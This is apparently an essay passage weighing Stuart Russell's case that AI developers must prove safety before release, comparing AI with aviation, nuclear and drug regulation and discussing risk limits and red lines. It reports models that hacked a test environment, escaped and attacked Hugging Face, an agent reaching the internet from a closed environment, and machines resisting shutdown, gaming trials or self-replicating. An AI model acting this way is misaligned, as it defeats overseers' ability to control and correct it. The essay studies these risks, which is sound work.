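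Sydney is weaker evidence than Russell suggests, because a model that had learned the style of love letters but had no goals might have written much the same pages. The pages do fit his more modest claim that nobody can tell what goals such a model has. But that claim only gives people a reason not to rule out a conflict, whereas a misstated objective, as in the Midas story, gives them a reason to predict one.

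Developers have since moved back towards explicit objectives. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports on a summer 2026 podcast in which Russell discussed the newer reasoning models. Developers train these models with "verified rewards", which are given when a check confirms that a result is correct. According to Gardels, such models pursue their objective relentlessly, by whatever means necessary. The Midas problem is therefore more relevant to the systems of 2026 than to the chatbots Russell described to the Senate.

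The step about interference doesn't require a survival instinct. A machine that is switched off will usually fail to reach its objective, so a machine that can foresee this will treat the switch as an obstacle. But a machine might be unable to plan that far ahead, or the losses from resisting might outweigh the value of the objective. A machine that is unsure what people want, which is the kind Russell hopes to build, might also accept being switched off. His conclusion therefore applies to the standard model and not to AI in general, so he can share Turing's expectation and still believe that people can avoid the outcome.

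Losing control would probably be permanent, because a machine that can defeat one attempt to stop it can probably defeat the next. Gardels quotes Russell's description of a "loss-of-control transition", after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". Russell thinks there is an earlier, less visible point, when the time left before that transition becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to say this point has already passed. That is hearsay, and nobody can measure either period, but it helps explain his urgency.

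### From a forecast to a rule

Even if all seven steps are right, they support only a forecast that people will probably lose control if developers keep to the standard model. They don't establish what anyone should do. Gonçalves thinks that Turing used the lecture's last paragraph to raise the ethical question of whether it would be sensible to build such machines. If he did, he seems to have seen no reason to stop.

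Getting from the forecast to Russell's rule requires the further premise that nobody may risk a permanent loss of control without first showing that their system will not cause it. This is a value judgement with two parts. The first is that people ought to stay in control. Russell acknowledged in the 2024 talk that some people would rather leave the planet to intelligent machines, adding, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that." The second is that the people who create the risk must provide the evidence beforehand. Russell has separate reasons for putting that duty on developers.

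Given this premise, the forecast doesn't have to be probable, because even a modest chance of a permanent loss could justify the rule. A critic who argues the probability down from 50 per cent to 5 has not refuted Russell. Ignorance also matters more, because a developer who doesn't know what goals a model has can hardly show that it is safe. Someone could still accept the whole forecast and reject the rule, perhaps because they expect a less careful rival to go ahead anyway.

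The argument also covers fewer systems than the rule does. The seven steps concern machines more capable than people, whereas in 2023 Russell wanted safety requirements for every AI system. One of his examples was ChatGPT's false claim that an Australian mayor had been convicted of paying bribes. That error may be a good reason to regulate chatbots as products, but it has nothing to do with machines taking control.

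### Would a clever machine want power?

Sceptics can attack the step from intelligence to power. Power comes from money, office, weapons and followers, and many people who have it are not remarkable thinkers. Intelligence also doesn't bring a wish to dominate. People compete for rank because evolution favoured ancestors who did so, and machines have no such ancestors. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen reaches a similar position for different reasons. He is less afraid of AI wiping out humanity than of "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

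Russell has a good answer on the wish to dominate, which is that his argument doesn't require machines to have one. "Competence is the problem," as he put it in December 2023, just as it is for a person who loses to a chess program that has no goals beyond the game. He can add that a language model learns from people, who did evolve to compete, and he lists becoming "rich and powerful" among the human goals that would be a problem in a machine.

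His answer on power is weaker. He points out that AI systems need no bodies or weapons to do great harm, because they can already send email, hire people and buy services, including DNA synthesis. But they can do these things only because people have given them access, which people could withhold. A very capable machine may also have weak spots. Russell's own research group showed that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. People might defeat a superior machine in the same way, at least until somebody repaired the weakness. It would be unwise to count on this, but it shows that greater intelligence tends to bring greater power but doesn't always.

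Franzen's fear is compatible with Russell's. Russell's argument doesn't relieve it, because solving the control problem would give a dictator the obedient machines he wants.

### Does the warning serve the industry?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a more senior researcher there, then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The science writer Philip Ball thought the news media far too credulous about both. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". He argued that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology able to end civilisation must be impressive, and that it draws attention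 away from fraud, deepfakes and the violation of artists' copyright. In October he went further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the industry had imposed. He said the companies have cultivated a myth of men so brilliant that their inventions are dangerous.

Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere. That makes his case harder to dismiss, because a sincere belief can still suit an employer.

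He is right about the numbers, and Russell is open to the same criticism. In Gardels's article, Russell cites AI executives who put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50 per cent. These figures show what executives are willing to say, but little about how they could know. But none of the seven steps depends on them. Who profits from a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true, and Turing and Wiener held this one before the industry existed, when they had nothing to sell.

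Russell's version would also make a poor sales pitch, since his rule could keep the companies' products off the market. In the 2024 talk he described how companies had resisted regulation. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, he said, there were attempts to define general-purpose AI systems as not being AI, which would have left them unregulated. This does not fully answer Ball, because a company can profit from talk of danger and still lobby against rules to reduce that danger.

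One can share both Ball's complaint and Russell's worry. According to Vesti, a Russian news site, the Alan Turing Institute in London warned in September 2026 that within five years people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The institute's head, George Williamson, added that technology companies should not lead the discussion alone.

### Did the model escape, or did engineers let it out?

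In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Some observers called this the first real case of a long-feared loss of control.

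The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disagrees. Etzioni (2026), in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, describes a debate in which he and Tegmark split over whether a rogue AI or human error caused the breakout. The case for human error is strong. Ball reports that another computer scientist, Melanie Mitchell, thinks OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She says operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, report that OpenAI had also told the models to hack, instructing them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

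However, Ortutay and colleagues also write that the models apparently chose Hugging Face as a target themselves, to get information that would help them complete their task. Human error explains how the models could get out, but not why they then broke into that company. A break-in that served their objective is what one would expect from Russell's account of the standard model.

The incident does not support the later steps. If Mitchell is right, the models did nothing to prevent a shutdown, and OpenAI regained control. Gardels goes too far in saying that AI has entered the loss-of-control transition. In the passage Gardels quotes, Russell describes that transition as still to come.

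Human error is still a worrying explanation, because the same people will be in charge of more capable models. Stan (2026) reports a second incident in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, in which an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment and ran for two and a half hours. An off switch is of limited use if nobody notices in time that it is needed. Etzioni and Tegmark disagreed about what had gone wrong in July, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that the companies cannot be left to regulate themselves.

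## Why should the developer have to prove safety?

Any rule about evidence has to settle who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses, because most people think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Russell wants the developer to lose, because he thinks it far worse to release a dangerous AI system than to hold back a safe one. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the system would otherwise do good. Releasing the system is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about one in 1,000. A regulator can't conclude that the chance is that low merely from a lack of evidence of danger.

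This explains why somebody should produce evidence before release, but not why it should be the developer. Russell defends making the developer responsible mostly by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and medicines. Readers have to piece together the moral argument from what he says elsewhere.

### Risk, knowledge and consent

The developer decides to build the system and collects the revenue, while most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. A company that doesn't pay for a harm has too little reason to look for it, and requiring the company to supply evidence moves some of the cost back to it. But a company that needs a favourable result is a poor judge of its own product. The profit motive is therefore a reason to have developers pay for the evidence and someone else assess it.

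The developer also knows the system best, since it holds the training data, the internal test results and the model itself. But Russell insists that developers don't understand their own models, which weakens this argument. In a January 2026 webinar, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), he imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aircraft. The companies tell the regulator that they can't guarantee anything, because they don't know how the birds work, and the birds keep eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean. Although such a company doesn't know enough about its birds to guarantee safety, it knows more than anyone else and can choose to build something else. Russell suggests that training a giant black box may be the wrong way to build a system that needs safety guarantees.

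Russell has also accused technology executives of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. People who play Russian roulette normally risk their own lives, not everyone else's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) instead compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A passenger could get off the plane, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction.

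Consent alone can't settle whether the developer should have to prove safety, though. People who live under a flight path never agreed to it individually, and most of them accept that a government may decide for them. The lack of consent is a good argument for public authorisation, but it doesn't determine how much evidence the public should demand, because voters could knowingly accept a weak case for safety.

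### Why not fine companies afterwards?

For most products, a company may sell first and pay for any damage later. Russell thinks highly of this approach. According to Stellar Moments, he argued in the webinar that liability makes companies need insurance, and that insurers then demand safety procedures. His example was early household electricity, which often caused fires and electrocutions. Insurers jointly set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify equipment, and he thinks people would have adopted electricity much more slowly without this certification.

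That worked because a house fire leaves the insurer, the court and most of the customers intact. Insurance can't compensate anyone for human extinction, and the damages from a much smaller disaster would exceed everything the company owns. Nor can the company recall a system that people can no longer switch off. This is Russell's best reason for demanding evidence in advance, but it applies only to the most dangerous systems. If a chatbot falsely calls a mayor a criminal, he can sue, and the company can pay him and correct the fault.

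Some researchers doubt that AI belongs in the special category. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare it to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. If they are right, society can correct most mistakes after they happen, and liability might provide much of the safety that Russell wants from proof.

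Russell also gives a practical reason. In July 2023, he told the senators that foundations and private individuals paid for most AI safety research. If companies could not sell a system without showing that it was controllable, they would have to pay for the research themselves. This incentive works if the evidence is expensive but obtainable. If no amount of money can produce it, a company may benefit more from spending on lobbying instead.

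### Aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets a published code. The wings must withstand one and a half times the greatest load engineers expect in service. A full cabin must empty within 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. Failures that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the agency defines in its guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test-fly a plane for a billion hours, so engineers analyse how components fail and calculate how often those failures would combine. They check the rest with ground and flight tests.

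According to Stellar Moments, Russell claimed that an aircraft engine must run for 80,000 hours without failure to be certified. That would take more than nine years of continuous running, whereas Section 33.87 of the FAA's regulations requires an endurance test of at least 150 hours. Russell may have been talking about an engine's working life or its expected failure rate. A 150-hour test can't establish decades of reliability, so confidence in an engine also depends on knowledge of how its metal parts wear out, on other tests, and on inspections in service.

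AI lacks both the code and the component analysis. Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless you want it to. A general-purpose AI system has countless uses and can do harm in as many ways, so nobody can list them all. Engineers used to assemble AI, like aircraft, from parts whose behaviour they could predict, but Russell told the senators that deep learning had ended this. Deep learning produces a network through an enormous number of small adjustments, and nobody can calculate its failure rate from a list of parts.

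Aviation also shows that a certified product can be unsafe. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, with Boeing employees doing much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. In the Stellar Moments account, Russell says that Boeing bypassed airworthiness certification to rush the plane to market. The actual events are a bigger problem for his argument, because Boeing did carry the burden of proof and satisfied the regulator with an unsafe aircraft.

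### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build the plant as well as to operate it. The evidence is mostly analysis, because companies don't test commercial reactors by causing meltdowns. Engineers calculate whether the emergency cooling would keep the metal around the fuel below about 1,200 degrees Celsius in a range of possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. They also map what could fail next in each accident and estimate the probability of each sequence of failures. The commission asks for "reasonable assurance" that the public will be safe, a much weaker standard than certainty.

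It is also less than Russell implies. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million per year. The commission's benchmark for serious core damage is one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times looser, although designers of some newer reactors calculate risks much closer to his figure.

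Nuclear licensing is the best model for what Russell wants for AGI, because it requires evidence of safety before construction. But a nuclear regulator can compare a proposed reactor with standard designs whose physics engineers understand. Russell conceded in July 2023 that AI has no such accepted template. He compared existing methods of making language models safer, such as training them on people's rankings of their answers, to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

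David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants companies to release their most advanced models only with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he also takes aviation as a model. He is asking for less than proof, since people build redundant layers because they expect some of them to fail. Extra layers help only if the same cause doesn't defeat them all. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators. An AI system able to plan could also be a common cause of failure. Unlike a reactor, it could look for ways around its safeguards, and it might get past several because it understood how each of them worked.

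### Medicines

Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. The year before, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. Since 1962, companies have also had to show that the drug works. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on increasingly large groups of people, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. It submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration, which weighs the benefits against the risks for a particular use and may accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill.

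Medicine is the hardest of the three comparisons for Russell's opponents to dismiss, because it deals with products that nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and regulators still approve drugs based on trials when the mechanism is uncertain. So a developer can't argue that an opaque system is impossible to regulate. But this also weakens Russell's suggestion that a black box may never deserve approval, since careful trials could be enough for some uses.

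Trials would be enough for fewer uses of AI than of medicine. A drug has a stated purpose and dose and its molecule stays the same, whereas a developer may update an AI system every few weeks, and customers may connect it to their email or bank accounts. An AI system might also recognise that it is in a trial and behave better until the trial ends, which a drug can't do. Trials also miss rare side effects, so regulators keep watching a drug after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Withdrawing an AI system would not help if people had already permanently lost control of it.

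### Do safety engineers accept the comparison?

Safety specialists have not been hostile to Russell, although he demands proof and they usually ask whether the risk is acceptable in a particular use. A reactor licence or a drug approval rests on that judgement. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Peter Ladkin (2024) called him one of the most cogent commentators on the subject. Another member, Les Chambers, had complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical systems. Ladkin added that carmakers and other engineering firms were also putting AI into such systems.

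Ladkin differs from Russell over the means. He expects technical standards, possibly backed by law, to constrain AI in safety-related systems, as they already do for other digital technology. But he was unimpressed by the progress so far. An international technical report on AI and functional safety appeared in January 2024 after years of work, and he thought its model of an AI component didn't match the ones engineers use in control systems. He also thought few of the people involved had any experience of AI before they began drafting standards. Besides, these standards deal with AI as part of a machine with a definite job, such as a car, so they offer little help with a system that may be asked to do anything.

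### Aviation learned from its crashes

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States did not pass a law requiring aircraft to have certificates until 1926. Designers learned a great deal from accidents in those years, and they continued to do so afterwards. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, was certified, but two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and the investigation taught engineers how repeated pressurisation weakens a cabin. If the authorities had demanded proof of safety in 1903, nobody could have told the Wrights what to prove. Perhaps AI needs a similar period of trial and error before anyone can write sensible safety rules for it.

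This is a good objection to a strict rule for ordinary AI systems, but it depends on accidents being small. An early crash killed a few people, and others could study the wreckage. In Gardels's article, Russell recalls an AI chief executive who expected governments not to act effectively until there was a Chernobyl-scale disaster. The executive regarded this as the best case, because the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later.

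Requiring a certificate also doesn't prevent experiments. Manufacturers fly prototypes for months before they carry a paying passenger, and a rule about deployment would leave AI developers similar room to test. But for AGI, Russell wants the control problem solved before construction, so there could be no equivalent of a test flight. Engineers would have to learn from theory and weaker systems, and what they learn from a weak system may not hold for a much stronger one. Russell can reply that nobody should test-fly an aircraft with the whole human race on board. That is a good reply, but it doesn't explain how anyone would collect enough evidence to begin construction.

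### Would the rule forbid everything?

Russell's rule resembles the precautionary principle of environmental law, which comes in milder and stricter versions. Under the milder 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage because full scientific certainty is lacking, but the declaration doesn't specify who must provide the evidence. Russell's rule is much closer to the stricter Wingspread Statement of 1998, in which a group of scientists and campaigners put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

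The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that a strict precautionary principle is paralysing, because refusing a technology carries risks too. A regulator who blocks a reactor for fear of a meltdown may keep a coal plant running, and by the usual estimates coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a company has a new model that is less likely to help with a cyberattack than the one it already sells, but can't prove that the new model never will. A rule that required proof only for new models would keep the worse one in use.

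One remedy is to compare a product with what people already use. American regulators clear many medical devices on evidence that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. A similar rule for AI would let the better model through, although after a long chain of such comparisons, a product can differ greatly from anything that was thoroughly tested. Russell's red lines would take the old model off the market as well, which is consistent but would leave the public with neither model.

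A better remedy is to keep the strict rule for catastrophic and irreversible harms. Few technologies might cause human extinction, so a rule limited to those would not paralyse everyday life. It would also fit Russell's argument in September 2026, as reported by InternetUA, that humanity has a right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after companies have invested trillions of dollars. But the rule he gave the Senate was broader and covered every AI system. Applied literally, it would probably have taken all the main chatbots off the market in 2023, since no company could prove that its chatbot would never defame anyone. That harm was real, but it was hardly serious enough to justify ignoring the chatbots' benefits.

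### What delay costs

About 60 million people die every year, and a sufficiently capable AI system might save some of them. Amodei makes this argument from personal experience. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

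In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says he thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will eventually die without some radical advance in medicine. This reasoning can favour taking very large risks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 90 per cent chance that it killed everyone immediately, the average would be 100 years, so the gamble would look better than never taking it.

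The comparison changes if people can wait and take a smaller risk later. About eight billion people are alive, and at most about 0.75 per cent of them would die because of a year's delay, even on the extravagant assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death. Someone who counts only people alive today, and counts them equally, should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 of a percentage point. If the risk is 10 per cent, as some executives have said, a year of safety research would only have to bring it below 9.25 per cent. Anyone who also counts future generations should be willing to wait much longer.

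Bostrom allows for safety improving over time. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That sequence is compatible with a rule about deployment, though Bostrom would accept far more risk than Russell does. But it conflicts with the 2025 statement Russell signed, which calls for development to stop.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to hold back AI development from progress in making it safe. A pause without such progress would lead to deaths and achieve very little. The most serious difficulty for Russell is that nobody may ever be able to supply the proof he wants. In that case, his "so be it" would mean never deploying powerful AI, and Bostrom's original comparison would become the relevant one.

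Russell answers that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI. He told Handelsblatt that the models that predict protein shapes, recognised with a Nobel Prize in 2024, are specialised tools that have little to do with AGI. It is also easier to show that a narrow tool is safe, because people can specify what it is for. This reduces the harm from delay but doesn't remove it, since specialised tools may not cure most major diseases as quickly as Amodei hopes.

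The surgery comparison also raises the problem of consent again. A patient chooses to have an operation, and the hospital checks the surgeon's qualifications beforehand. An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a risk that the parents of a healthy child would refuse, but deploying superintelligence would expose all of them to the same risk.

Amodei accepts some delay, despite his family history, but Russell objects that safety requirements can't depend on how much time a slowdown provides. InternetUA reports that Russell compared Amodei's plan to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests.

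## How safe would a system have to be, and in what respects?

If safety requirements can't depend on a timetable, Russell has to set the required level some other way. His statements about that level have varied. In 2023 he spoke of "absolute certainty". In January 2026 he suggested to a German newspaper that the acceptable risk of extinction was probably zero, and in September InternetUA reported his figure as one in 100 million per year.

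### Certainty, zero and one in 100 million

Russell used the absolute and the numerical standards at the same time, rather than gradually retreating from one to the other. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, from December 2025, he compared life with superintelligence to boarding an aircraft that never lands, and said people can't board unless they are "absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". In the same interview he put the acceptable chance of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. According to Stellar Moments, he suggested one in 100 million per year in his webinar of 29 January 2026, the day the German newspaper printed his "zero".

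The two might fit together as they do for aircraft. Passengers can be sure that the engineers and inspectors did their jobs and still run a tiny risk of crashing. Zero risk also can't be a working limit, because no evidence could ever establish it. The number is therefore the best guide to what Russell would accept.

Russell derived his limit from nuclear power. He reasoned that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a meltdown per year, they should accept only a chance of extinction 10 to 100 times smaller. The meltdown figure is questionable because it is much stricter than the American benchmark of one in 10,000, and Russell himself used one in a million at a Munich conference in January 2026, according to Koch in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. Applied to the American benchmark, the same reasoning would give a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

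Extinction is also far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Extinction today would kill about two million times as many. Even from Russell's starting point, a limit scaled to the number of deaths would be about one in 20 trillion per year.

In Munich, Russell offered a better comparison, with the risk from an asteroid. An impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happens very roughly once in 100 million years, so under his limit AI could add about as much risk of extinction as people already face from space. That is a judgement about what risk is tolerable, and it doesn't depend on anyone's figures for reactors.

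The limit is still incomplete. Russell applied it to extinction in January and to loss of control in September. The September version is stricter, because people could lose control of AI and still survive. He also doesn't say whether the limit covers each AI system or all of them together. If regulators licensed 1,000 systems that each just met the limit, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be about one in 100,000 per year.

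### Eighty-two deaths a year

With 8.2 billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million amounts to 82 expected deaths a year, fewer than airliner crashes cause in most years. That figure averages a one in 100 million chance that everybody dies with the far likelier outcome that nobody does.

A single 10 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million expected lives. He must mean 0.1 of a percentage point, because a relative cut of 0.1 per cent, from 10 to 9.99 per cent, would save only 820,000.

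Expected deaths understate what is at stake for anyone who cares about future generations, since extinction would also prevent those generations from existing. They also don't show how risk accumulates over time. A constant risk of one in 100 million per year adds up to about one in a million over a century, but to 63 per cent over 100 million years. Nobody needs to plan that far ahead, but Russell asks how people can keep power forever, and that would require the yearly risk to keep falling.

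### What "beyond reasonable doubt" would allow

Jurors in a criminal trial have to decide how sure they are that the accused committed the crime. *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* reports that legal scholars place the American civil standard, a "preponderance of the evidence", at a probability just over 50%. The criminal standard is well above that.

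Courts are generally reluctant to express the criminal standard of proof as a percentage, but individual judges have tried. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, asked his colleagues for a figure, and their answers ranged from 76 to 95 per cent. In C. M. A. McCauliff's survey of 171 federal judges, published in 1982, the average was about 90. That is close to the 91 per cent implied by the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Jurors are less consistent, and researchers who infer a threshold from jurors' decisions instead of asking for one often find a much lower figure.

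A regulator who was 90 per cent sure that a system would not wipe out humanity would still be accepting a 10 per cent chance that it would. If regulators applied the standard in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* as those judges do, they could therefore approve a system as dangerous as some executives say theirs may become. Even a 1 per cent risk is a million times as high as one in 100 million.

| Standard | Remaining chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
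|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | None | None |
| Russell's number | One in 100 million per year | 82 per year |
| 99 per cent sure of survival | 1 per cent, once | 82 million |
| Reasonable doubt, as judges put it | About 10 per cent, once | About 820 million |

The signatories surely didn't intend this, and the table is slightly unfair to them. A numerical limit sets how dangerous a system may be, while the legal phrase sets how sure someone must be before deciding. A regulator could use both by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that the yearly risk is below one in 100 million.

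The chance that a safety analysis is wrong can raise the overall risk far above Russell's limit. Suppose a developer's analysis puts the annual risk at one in 100 million, which is the limit, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000 per year, 1,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, a developer needs both a low estimate and an analysis that is very unlikely to be wrong.

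A mathematical proof guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions are true, but somebody still has to check that they are true of the actual machine and its surroundings. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes this point on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are more pessimistic than Russell about superintelligence. They don't ask for a literal proof of good behaviour, which they think is probably impossible even in principle.

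Many of Russell's allies also use "proof" loosely. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of international meetings of AI scientists, puts the burden of proof on developers and would let them meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". These are very different kinds of evidence, and only quantitative guarantees would directly show that a system met a numerical limit.

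### Ten per cent over what period?

Russell often contrasts his limit with the estimates of company leaders, but the two are not in the same units. The December 2025 interview gives 25 per cent for Amodei, 20 per cent for Elon Musk and 10 per cent for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but no time period for any of them. People also estimate different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" means extinction to some and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Amodei's 25 per cent was for catastrophic harm, which is broader than extinction.

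A usable risk estimate needs a stated period. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports Hubinger's warning about the next ten years. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1 per cent per year, or a million times Russell's limit. The same risk spread over a century is about 0.1 per cent per year, or 100,000 times the limit.

Koch reports that Russell told the Munich audience AI was off by a factor of ten million. That figure is right only if the whole 10 per cent risk falls within a single year. A month earlier, Russell had said that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". He didn't show his working then, but the result fits a risk of one in 1,000 per year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century.

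Correcting the units is a weak defence for the companies, because even the smallest of these ratios is enormous. A better defence is that the estimates may not be measurements of danger. According to Axios, researchers inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Under Russell's rule, however, that uncertainty counts against the developer.

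Optimists would also struggle to meet Russell's limit. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses such estimates as wild guesses, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is one in 1,000 per year and an AI catastrophe is 1,000 times less likely. The chance of an AI catastrophe would then be one in a million per year, which is still 100 times Russell's limit.

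Nobody can currently show that a powerful system meets the limit, because nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate. Stellar Moments adds that malicious users search for weaknesses, which makes AI harder to assess than a random hazard such as an earthquake. Running the system and counting disasters would take far too many trials to be practical. In practice, the limit would therefore ban any system that might plausibly cause extinction.

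Russell accepts this consequence. He told the senators that a developer's inability to comply was no excuse. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, likewise argues that the level of safety should depend on what humanity needs for its protection, not on what developers can achieve. This is persuasive when the risk is extinction, but much less so for the lesser harms that Russell's rule also covers.

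### Nine things a system must not do

Russell would tolerate some harms more often than others. In the webinar he suggested that it might be acceptable for a system to impersonate a human once a month. It is unclear from the summary whether he meant once a month for each user or in total. If 100 million people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot, once a month for each user is about one in 30 conversations, while once a month in total is one in three billion.

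A definition of "safe" therefore needs a list of harms as well as a number, and Russell doubts that anyone could complete the list. But he told a conference in Hong Kong that people can write down some things they definitely don't want a system to do (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). Red lines are based on this idea.

The longest version of his list is in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which he wrote with eight colleagues. The candidates would forbid an AI system to:

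- copy itself autonomously
- break into computer systems
- advise on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attack people, except perhaps in authorised military use
- impersonate a human
- defame real people
- carry out unauthorised surveillance
- disclose private information without permission
- discriminate

The red lines limit the system's behaviour, whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent must not spy through somebody's webcam, even if that would help with a legitimate request. Russell and his colleagues explicitly do not recommend all nine for regulation. They suggest that a good red line should be clear enough to measure, forbid something severe and obviously unacceptable, and apply everywhere. They admit that some of their candidates fail to meet these criteria. For instance, whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows.

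Russell calls compliance necessary but not sufficient for safety, and his favourite example shows why. The software that selects posts on social media doesn't copy itself, hack anything or pretend to be a person. It could comply with every item on the list and still, if he is right about its effects, manipulate users and polarise societies. Chatbots could also avoid crossing a red line in any single conversation and still, as Russell imagined in July 2023, gradually make the public more hostile to China until a nuclear war became more likely.

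### Self-replication and defamation

Supporters of the line against self-replication don't agree on what it covers, even though copying a file is a definite event. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts only a separate, running copy with the same functions, made without human help. A system could evade that definition by making a slightly worse copy. The IDAIS scientists also include the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, and the article on the OECD's site includes a system that improves itself.

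The broader definitions close the loophole but depend heavily on human approval. Engineers routinely let software start extra copies of a program when demand rises. If an AI agent does so under a general instruction to keep a service running, it is unclear whether anybody has approved the copies. Lawmakers could settle this by requiring a named person to authorise each copy or set a maximum number. The article on the OECD's site recommends that experts draw such lines by agreeing on clear cases at either end and narrowing the grey area between them, which seems feasible for self-replication.

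Defamation is much harder. Russell and his colleagues, writing for the World Economic Forum, note that the law has grey areas and differs between countries. In England, a defendant who relies on truth usually has to prove it, whereas in the United States, a politician who sues must show that the statement was false and that the publisher knew this or was reckless about it. The same chatbot output could therefore count as defamation in London but not in New York.

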